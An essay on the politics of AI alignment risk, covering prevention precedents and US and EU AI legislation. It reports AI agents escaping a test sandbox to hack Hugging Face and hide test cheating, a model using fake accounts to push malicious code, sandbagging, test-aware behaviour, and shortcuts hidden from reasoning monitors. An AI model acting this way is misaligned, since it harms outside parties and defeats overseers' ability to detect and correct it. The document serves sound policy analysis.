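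Most of the organisations paying for repairs would themselves have suffered without them, so few had reason to lobby against the work. The problem also had a fixed date, which most long-horizon harms lack. The case is only a partial counterexample, because serious spending began when the harm was already close.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. One exception was a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, that miscalculated the ages of about 150 pregnant women and gave them wrong Down's syndrome screening results. Many people concluded that the Y2K scare had been a hoax. The economist John Quiggin made a more careful case, pointing out that countries and small organisations that had done little to prepare also had few problems. Defenders of the preparations reply that many of them were using software its makers had already repaired, and that others had less old software to begin with.

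Successful prevention is often disputed afterward because people can see what it cost but can only estimate what would have happened without it. NASA scientists estimated this for ozone with a computer model of a world where CFC production kept growing. UCAR's *Ozone past and future* reports that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065, and that people in much of the United States would have sunburned in five to seven minutes on a clear summer day. *Doomsday Déjà vu*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, instead calls the Montreal Protocol a "cautionary tale". A politician who prevents a disaster therefore has no event to point to and may have to defend the cost.

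### Evidence as a reason to wait

Anyone who wants to put off prevention can ask for more proof. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic AI risks in 2024, he said the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that such a standard can delay action until it is too late and make the evidence harder to get.

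One reason is that the available evidence covers some risks better than others. Companies decide what to disclose, and Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also find it easier to measure whether a model insults a group of people than whether it subtly favours others over them. Records of past harms can't include kinds of accident that haven't happened yet. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful flights made engineers less alert to warnings before it exploded in 1986.

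They also argue that industries have used demands for proof as a tactic. They print three quotations that are hard to tell apart with the subject removed, and ask readers to guess where each comes from. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from a 1990 paper by the physicist Fred Singer, who thought climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third is from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed the California AI bill.

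The resemblance is a good reason for suspicion, but it proves less than it seems to. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so the doctor was asking Congress to disregard strong evidence. The evidence for the most serious AI risks is thinner. Tobacco and climate change are also cases where the warnings turned out to be right, and people used much the same words to ask for proof of warnings that turned out to be false.

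In the stronger part of the paper, Casper and colleagues separate "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on releasing some models would be substantive, while a duty to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents would be a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 process rules, including whistleblower protection, and some have since appeared in state laws on frontier AI.

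The standard of proof for a rule should depend on the rule's cost. Suppose an AI accident would do $100 billion of damage. A reporting rule that costs $50 million a year and cuts the chance of the accident by a tenth is worthwhile if that chance is above 0.5 percent a year. A ban that costs $50 billion a year and removes the danger completely is worthwhile only if the chance is above 50 percent. Legislators could reasonably pass the reporting rule and reject the ban on the same evidence.

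This puts Casper and colleagues closer to their opponents than their tone suggests. They criticise a 2024 proposal for evidence-based AI policy, five of whose seventeen authors had not disclosed ties to companies. But that proposal would require strong evidence only before "highly committal policy", and Casper and colleagues accept a similar condition for substantive rules.

### The cost of acting too early

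Prevention can injure people too. In 1976 an American soldier died of swine flu, and health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people before stopping the programme that December. The epidemic never came, but the vaccine appears to have caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse people, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The victims were identifiable, and the officials responsible could not point to an epidemic they had prevented to justify the harm.

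When evidence is weak, governments can also choose the wrong remedy. Manufacturers adopted CFCs because earlier refrigerants were poisonous or flammable, so the ozone problem came partly from a safety improvement. Process rules do less damage when they are mistaken, but they can still become paperwork that gives false comfort. New York City's audits of hiring software showed that requiring information to be published may produce very little of it.

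Delay itself does harm when the damage is hard to reverse. Some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for a century or more, so the countries that wanted strict controls argued, without waiting for certainty, that each year of delay would make later cuts more expensive. Sean Davis, an American government climate scientist, said in The Conversation's *Ozone hole is both environmental success story and global threat* (2018) that scientists knew less about the risks of CFCs in 1987 than they knew about greenhouse gases by 2018.

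The negotiators started with a partial cut and tightened it as evidence arrived. Benedick (2005), who had led the American delegation, told a Senate committee that the list of controlled chemicals grew from eight to more than 90. In 2016 the treaty's members also agreed to cut many of the substitutes for CFCs, which had turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases.

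## Alignment risk in politics from 2023 to 2026

In early 2023, people who worried about alignment risk lacked two advantages that countries had when they agreed to protect the ozone layer: measurements of the damage, and companies that could sell something else in place of the harmful product. ChatGPT was a few months old, and the feared systems didn't exist yet. The table scores alignment risk at that time on the six features of a politically legible harm.

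| Feature | Alignment risk in early 2023 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim | Nobody yet. If the warnings were right, the victims would be everyone. | Missing |
| Identifiable culprit | A few famous companies, none of which had done the thing people feared. | Partial |
| Short causal chain | A listener had to accept several steps about how training shapes a system's aims. | Missing |
| Datable event | Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023 but hurt nobody. | Missing |
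| Organised claimants | Some researchers and a few small nonprofits. | Partial |
| Legal hook | No agency was responsible, and the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. | Missing |

Biased hiring software scores better than this, because it has probably already cost people jobs and discrimination law may cover it.

### Four predictions

The earlier cases suggest how lawmakers would treat a harm with such a low score:

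1. No legislature will pass a binding law on it before a datable event.
2. Once an event happens, lawmakers will turn general concern into bills.
3. The laws that pass will make companies disclose information, but won't limit what they may build or release.
4. Harms with visible victims and organised claimants will keep getting laws first.

Australia passed a law on violent videos within three weeks of the Christchurch attack. Colorado kept its requirement to notify job applicants but dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, which suggests that disclosure rules withstand lobbying better than stricter duties do. Congress passed the Take It Down Act almost unanimously for victims who could describe what had happened to them.

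Nobody published this list in 2023, and some of the cases behind it overlapped with the politics of alignment risk. A correct prediction from it is therefore weaker evidence than a correct forecast made in advance would have been.

### Alarm without an event

Well-known scientists began the public argument before any AI disaster had occurred. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. He put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Later that month, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

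In March 2023 the British government published a plan for AI that relied on existing regulators and proposed no new law. By November it had hosted an international summit on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and founded an AI Safety Institute to test them. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) finds that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. The new approach consisted of research and diplomacy. Companies let the institute test their models voluntarily, and the summit's commitments had no legal force.

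In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of the largest AI models report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

The European Union passed a binding law, the AI Act. Legislators began work on it before ChatGPT appeared and added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice explains these duties and includes loss of control among the risks that developers must examine. The Act also lets the European Commission demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, and fine developers that do not comply.

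### California's veto and three state laws

California came close to enacting its own AI safety law in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass deaths or a comparable disaster. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

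California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He asked for more evidence and objected that a rule based on a model's size and cost would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report emphasised transparency.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, Senate Bill 53, which makes developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law defines catastrophic risk to include a model evading its developer's control, so it counts as a law on alignment risk. Unlike the vetoed bill, it doesn't require a developer to hold back a dangerous model.

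New York's RAISE Act also lost its ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state legislature passed the act with the ban in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace much of it with text close to California's. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

Illinois then added annual independent audits through Senate Bill 315. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it was the first state law to require them and the third comprehensive state law on frontier AI. The next table lists these laws alongside the breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The attack dates come from Hugging Face's own account, which Fortune (2026) turned into a timeline.

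| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs California's SB 53. |
| December 2025 | Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act. |
| 27 May 2026 | The Illinois House passes SB 315 unanimously. |
| 6 July 2026 | Governor Pritzker signs SB 315. |
| 9 to 13 July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face. |
| 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI says that its models were responsible. |

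All three governors signed before the breach, the last one only three days before. *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) reported the unanimous House vote six weeks before the attack began. OpenAI's agents had reportedly also attacked a software service called RubyGems around May, but the public didn't learn of this until September, so it can't have influenced the vote.

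The prediction that no binding law would come before a datable event has therefore failed, in the three states as well as in Europe. The release of ChatGPT was a product launch that did no sudden harm, so the prediction's defenders could call it the event only if any striking news counted, and then nothing could disprove the prediction.

The prediction was also stronger than the evidence supported. The US securities regulator had proposed its market-access rule four months before the flash crash, and governments agreed to the ozone treaty without being able to name a victim. In each of the three states, the governor could offer companies a rule they could accept. Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a large developer can't easily avoid all three laws.

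The prediction did hold for Congress, which had passed nothing that bound frontier developers when the breach happened.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment with restricted internet access. Its AI agents got onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face while looking for help with the test. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the agents ran on a combination of models, including the recently launched GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

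Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. No one was physically harmed.

Chris Painter, president of the nonprofit evaluator METR, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that about 700 of them took part in the breach. He said they had found ways to cheat on the tests and then spent days trying to hide it. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, quotes him as calling the breach "an offshoot" of that larger effort to cheat. This closely matches the definition of alignment risk, because the agents pursued a good score in a way their developer hadn't intended and their concealment made them harder to correct.

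The breach raised alignment risk's score on most of the six features. It had dates, a company that admitted responsibility, and a causal chain that could be explained in one sentence. California already had a law against unauthorised access to computers, and the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under it on 29 September. The group sought no damages, only an order barring OpenAI's agents from accessing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The weakest feature was still the victim, because a technology company that had contained the damage is much less moving than a bereaved parent.

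About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said its models had also left a testing environment and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. In the same month, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

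### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Congress did little about the breach for seven weeks, perhaps partly because members are usually away in August. Then on 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By superintelligence he meant AI that far exceeds human abilities. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

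Other researchers had said much the same to smaller audiences. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 over safety, his post drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg offers two explanations for why Coxon drew 100 million. The first is that public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, so many people were already angry with the industry. The second is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't show that Coxon was right.

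A simpler reason is that Coxon could point to the breach, whereas Hinton, Leike and Sharma all spoke before it. Several Anthropic colleagues backed Coxon in public, including Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. It isn't possible to tell from one resignation which of these reasons mattered most.

Senators from both parties responded within days. The Republican Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Josh Hawley, another Republican, opened an investigation on 10 September and sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October. He thought it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026), and he used the recent warnings about extinction to support his inquiry (Kapko, *Hawley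 probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

In Deborah Stone's terms, Hawley was turning a mechanical cause into negligence. The *New York Times* strengthened that case at the end of September by reporting that OpenAI staff had raised cybersecurity concerns months before the breach.

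Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined Hawley's invitation to attend. Hawley summarised what the law should say as "If you break it, you pay for it". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "our warning shots". But several senators worried about falling behind China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China wouldn't pause if America did, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, also feared a competitive disadvantage. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy.

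### Promises at the White House

President Trump was already influencing frontier releases before the breach. In June he ordered federal reviews of the most powerful systems before their public release. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Anthropic had to pull two models, Fable 5 and Mythos, over fears that hackers would use them. These concerns were about criminals using models that obeyed them, which isn't alignment risk, but the government could use the same power to stop a model that misbehaved on its own.

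The rules for the reviews are unclear. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Trump on 9 September to publish the voluntary White House AI framework behind them. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" and objects that Congress never authorised it.

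Trump has largely brushed off the warnings and says the country must not fall behind China, according to WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026). A senior Pentagon official rejected Coxon's claim outright, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. In March, the White House had asked Congress in *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to ensure that national security agencies had the technical capacity to understand frontier models and plans to deal with any dangers.

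At the end of September Trump met the heads of the leading companies, and six of them signed a four-point commitment covering internal controls, independent audits and review by a board committee. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX. Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce it and that Trump continued to oppose federal legislation.

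In early December the companies agreed that by the end of the month each would form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls were due by 31 January 2027, and each company would aim to hold its first board review by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

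Alignment concerns delayed one model without any law requiring it. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI did this despite competitive pressure, which is evidence against the view that the industry ignores the problem. But OpenAI wrote the standards, ran the tests and made the decision itself, and a company under more commercial pressure might decide differently.

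### The bills in Congress

Lawmakers had been proposing AI rules before the breach. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill for federal testing of advanced AI in September 2025. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, including one that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers. None had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

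Members of Congress still responded quickly to the resignation. Two days after Coxon's posts, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026), and the Republican John Kennedy prepared an AI kill switch bill. By then members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that there was no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill, Hawley's, or a ban proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders.

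A bill from Sanders, an independent, and the Democratic representative Greg Casar would outlaw the development and deployment of superintelligent AI and pause work on advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules. It goes further than any other bill before Congress, and nothing like it has passed in any of the cases.

Three other bills had more detailed provisions by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter *Transformer*, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

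| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Rules on release | No binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval before release | Models must meet government standards |
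| Main weakness | The least prescriptive of the three | No Republican sponsor | Most measures start after 18 months |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, which could rule out fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues support strong regulation and call the bills an "immensely positive sign", but they think 18 months is too long to wait.

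As predicted, an event turned concern into bills. Proposals became stronger and more numerous after July, and the breach was the main example at the Senate hearing. The case also shows the limit of Birkland's idea of a focusing event, because most of the political response followed a resignation, which harmed nobody and disclosed no new accident.

So far, American law fits the prediction that the rules that pass will require disclosure and set no limits. The California and New York bills each lost a requirement to hold back dangerous models before the governors signed them. Illinois's audits go further than disclosure but don't let the state stop a release. The prediction failed in Europe, where the AI Act requires companies to reduce risks and gives the Commission power over what stays on the market. It would also fail in the United States if Congress passed any of the three bills in its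 present form. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### The case for existing law

Some critics of the industry thought Congress was reacting to the wrong thing. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-leaning magazine *The American Prospect*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argue that Coxon's claim set off a mass panic. They consider panic the worst setting for making policy and say the government could simply use the laws it has.

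The AI Now Institute, a research group, had made a similar argument in 2023. Two of its leaders, both former Federal Trade Commission (FTC) officials, said the commission could already use its powers over competition and consumer harm against AI companies. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, gave this view some support at the September hearing, where he listed state negligence and product liability law, along with laws against unfair or deceptive practices, as possible ways to hold developers responsible.

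On 12 November, a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, and their complaint cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Executives who signed the 2023 extinction statement may have to explain in court why their companies kept developing the technology.

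Existing law is better at responding to harms than preventing them. A court can order compensation for a break-in, but Hugging Face's losses seem to have been modest, and compensation is no use after the kind of disaster Coxon described. Criminal statutes usually require proof of what a person intended, which is hard to find when an agent acts on its own. Ohm himself wanted new legislation, and asked Congress to consider strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, where agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Developers will also have trouble obeying the law if they can't tell which laws apply to them. Anthropic acknowledged similar uncertainty in its prospectus, where it warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

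### Who gains from the alarm

Wimbish and Dayen also suspect the companies' motives. OpenAI and Anthropic spend enormous sums, and an industry-wide slowdown would save them money without letting a rival get ahead. In the week after Coxon's resignation, Altman said he would not pursue a stock market listing that year because of "everything happening with safety". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace and suggested that the largest firms be allowed to coordinate. Wimbish and Dayen call this "cartelization" and point to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up a standards body.

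An agreement among AI firms to slow down raises a reasonable worry about a cartel. When competitors agree to produce less, prices usually rise and newcomers suffer, which is why antitrust law exists. But such an agreement would look much the same whether its purpose was safety or profit. Limits set by government could remove some of this suspicion, which is an argument for legislation over leaving the matter to the firms.

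Coxon doesn't fit this theory well. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before his shares would have vested, and he said he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but it isn't evidence about his former employer. The companies' self-interest also doesn't settle whether the risk is real, since a tobacco firm that profits from nicotine gum can still be right that cigarettes kill.

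The companies' influence is easier to see in the drafting of bills. On 16 October *Politico* published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The Next Web reported that month that the bill would have let the government block a model only by persuading a court that catastrophe was imminent. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model harder than it already was, and that a weak law could use up the opportunity for a strong one. Sam Hiner made the same complaint about Colorado's chatbot bill. Anthropic promised to rewrite a part of its own bill that would have overridden some state laws.

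Other parts of the industry have spent money to keep regulation light. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The industry is therefore divided, and companies pay for much of the argument on both sides.

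Consumer and child-safety groups have become a counterweight. ARI (2026) published a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, signed by groups including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and AI safety organisations. The signatories asked for mandatory government standards, compulsory independent audits and protection for stronger state laws. In 2023, campaigners on alignment risk had no allies like these, which have members and have lobbied for years on other subjects.

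### What voters put first

The polls from the summer are mostly about data centres. Reuters and Ipsos found that 64 percent of respondents didn't think it was good to build data centres rapidly, and 77 percent worried about rising electricity prices. In polls by Gallup and for *The Economist*, at least 71 percent opposed a data centre in their area, more than opposed a nuclear plant. A poll for *Transformer* found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown.

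None of these results shows how voters would rank the risks. A person can oppose a data centre because of her electricity bill and also want slower AI development because she fears that humans will lose control of it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments come closer to a ranking, but they date from 2024, when there was no known breach like the one at Hugging Face.

Since 2025 Congress has passed the Take It Down Act, states have passed chatbot laws, and voters have restricted data centres in dozens of towns. Congress has passed no binding law on frontier AI. In the last week of September, with the Senate about to leave for the election campaign, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing was a weak one on consumers' electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

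The prediction that visible, organised harms would keep taking precedence held for Congress. The results in the states were more mixed, because California, New York and Illinois legislated on frontier AI while many states still had no chatbot law. In September 2026 alignment risk may have received more attention in Washington than any other AI harm, which the prediction would not have suggested.

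Political priority doesn't guarantee legislation either. Congress has repeatedly stalled on a bipartisan bill to protect children online, even though the issue has grieving parents, well-known culprits and years of hearings behind it. Its leaders also did little with a bipartisan working group's 2024 proposal to spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI, including safeguards. Congress rarely regulates technology, so it would probably have been slow to act on alignment risk however that risk scored on the six features.

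The SAFE AI and MONITOR bills also had to compete for lawmakers' time when they appeared in December. Committees in both chambers were questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether the company's chips had reached China through a firm called Megaspeed. Members of both parties were angry and were already planning more hearings on it.

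## Alignment risks that no single event reveals

The Hugging Face breach gave lawmakers an alignment failure with a date, a culprit and a resemblance to burglary, which voters already understood. Other alignment failures lack these features. An AI system can give slightly bad advice thousands of times, or behave well only while somebody is testing it. People can also lose influence over their own institutions without any system breaking a rule.

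### Break-ins and bad advice

Another dramatic case that summer, besides Hugging Face, came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. People can understand this kind of deception without technical training.

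Even after a break-in, people can disagree about its cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models got into outside systems. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then wrote to Congress that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", which in Deborah Stone's terms is a story of accident. It later backed away from the letter. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, agreed the company could have handled it better.

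Lawmakers have much less evidence to act on when an AI system's aims are only slightly wrong. Suppose a ministry uses an AI system to score 10,000 grant applications, and training has given the system a mild preference for applications written in its own style. The preference changes 2 percent of the decisions, or 200. An official who rereads 50 decisions at random has about a 36 percent chance of seeing none of the 200, and any she does see will look like judgement calls. Rejected applicants can't detect the pattern either, because they have no other decisions to compare with their own.

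Something similar could happen inside an AI company, where models do a growing share of the research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse work than it could, spread over so many tasks that none of them looks wrong. If a model did this to research on controlling AI, progress would slow, and the engineers might conclude that the research was hard. Anthropic judges that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from this.

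### Good behaviour during tests

Developers and governments test models partly to see whether they misbehave when they have an incentive to. The results mean much less if a model can tell a test from ordinary use and behaves better in the test, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. This can happen without any plan on the model's part, because training rewards good behaviour in situations that often resemble tests, and the model may learn to behave well only in situations like those.

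The British institute and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that the two disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. More tests of the same sort won't settle the dispute, because both explanations predict good scores. In March, METR (2026) objected that evaluation awareness might weaken Anthropic's alignment tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

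Training can also remove the visible sign of a fault without fixing the fault. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or software can check it for signs of trouble. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google describes a training run in which it accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for shortcuts. The shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

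A regulator who received only the first figure would have recorded a large improvement. Google published both figures and cited the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic has had a related problem. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's August report, has a section on how often Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure. A fault that becomes harder to see is politically worse than one that was always hidden, because officials may believe it has been fixed.

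### Gradual disempowerment

A danger is hardest to see when no single system causes it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as smaller disruptions that accumulate and weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed argument for alignment risks that no single event reveals. It assumes no sudden jump in what AI can do and no AI system scheming for power. This stretches the usual meaning of alignment risk, because each system may do exactly what its owner asks. Nobody intends the combined result, though, and competition makes it hard for anyone to correct.

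Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this. A customer can buy a coffee because she earns money to pay for it and because many farmers, shippers and baristas are working for their own reasons. Their argument depends only on the weaker claim that things could get far worse, even if these systems already serve much of humanity badly, as critics can argue. They accept, for example, that markets have sustained human trafficking.

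The second premise is that two forces keep these systems aligned with human interests. One is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is dependence, since even a dictatorship that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has reason to educate them and keep their cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this dependence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

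Oil states are a rough test of the second premise. Governments funded by oil need their taxpayers less, and many of them are autocracies, as the argument would suggest. But Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and is still a democracy, so elections and courts can survive when a government depends less on its citizens' taxes. However, Norway had those institutions before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to do nearly everything else.

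The third premise is that both forces weaken if AI replaces human work and thought. American workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. If AI did most of the work, most of the income would no longer go to workers. They would have less to spend, and their strikes would no longer threaten anyone.

Economists usually answer the worry that AI will replace workers by pointing out that earlier machines destroyed some jobs and created others. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a loom or a calculator automated a narrow task, while AI may also do the new jobs. They disagree about whether there will always be enough work that people do better than AI, or that customers want a person to do. Pensioners complicate the argument that people lose political influence when their work is no longer needed, because they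 do little paid work and politicians still court them. But their votes carry weight in states that depend on younger workers, so their example doesn't show that votes alone would be enough.

The fourth premise is that AI will make institutions better at pursuing their existing bad incentives. A company that profits when people can't stop scrolling will get better at keeping them scrolling. People will have AI too, and an assistant that really worked for its user could warn her about a manipulative app. But Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each system with its designers' intentions isn't enough. A firm whose managers insist on understanding every decision may lose its customers to a firm that lets software decide, even if both use perfectly obedient software.

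Fifth, they argue that the systems affect one another, so people cannot rely on any one of them to correct the others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on influencing elections and public opinion. The links could also work in people's favour, since a government might tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues call this result "relative disempowerment", a prosperous society in which people live well but no longer control its direction. Some readers will think that outcome acceptable.

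They conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to afford land and energy. This is the weakest step because it requires safeguards to fail in most of the world and never recover. Governments have sometimes reversed course when enough voters lost their livelihoods. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume technical progress continues uninterrupted while human influence fades.

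Wages may also be a misleading warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise for a while as AI takes over tasks and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, a politician who raised the alarm early would do so while voters' pay was rising.

### Scoring the four kinds

Here is how each kind does on the six features of a politically legible harm.

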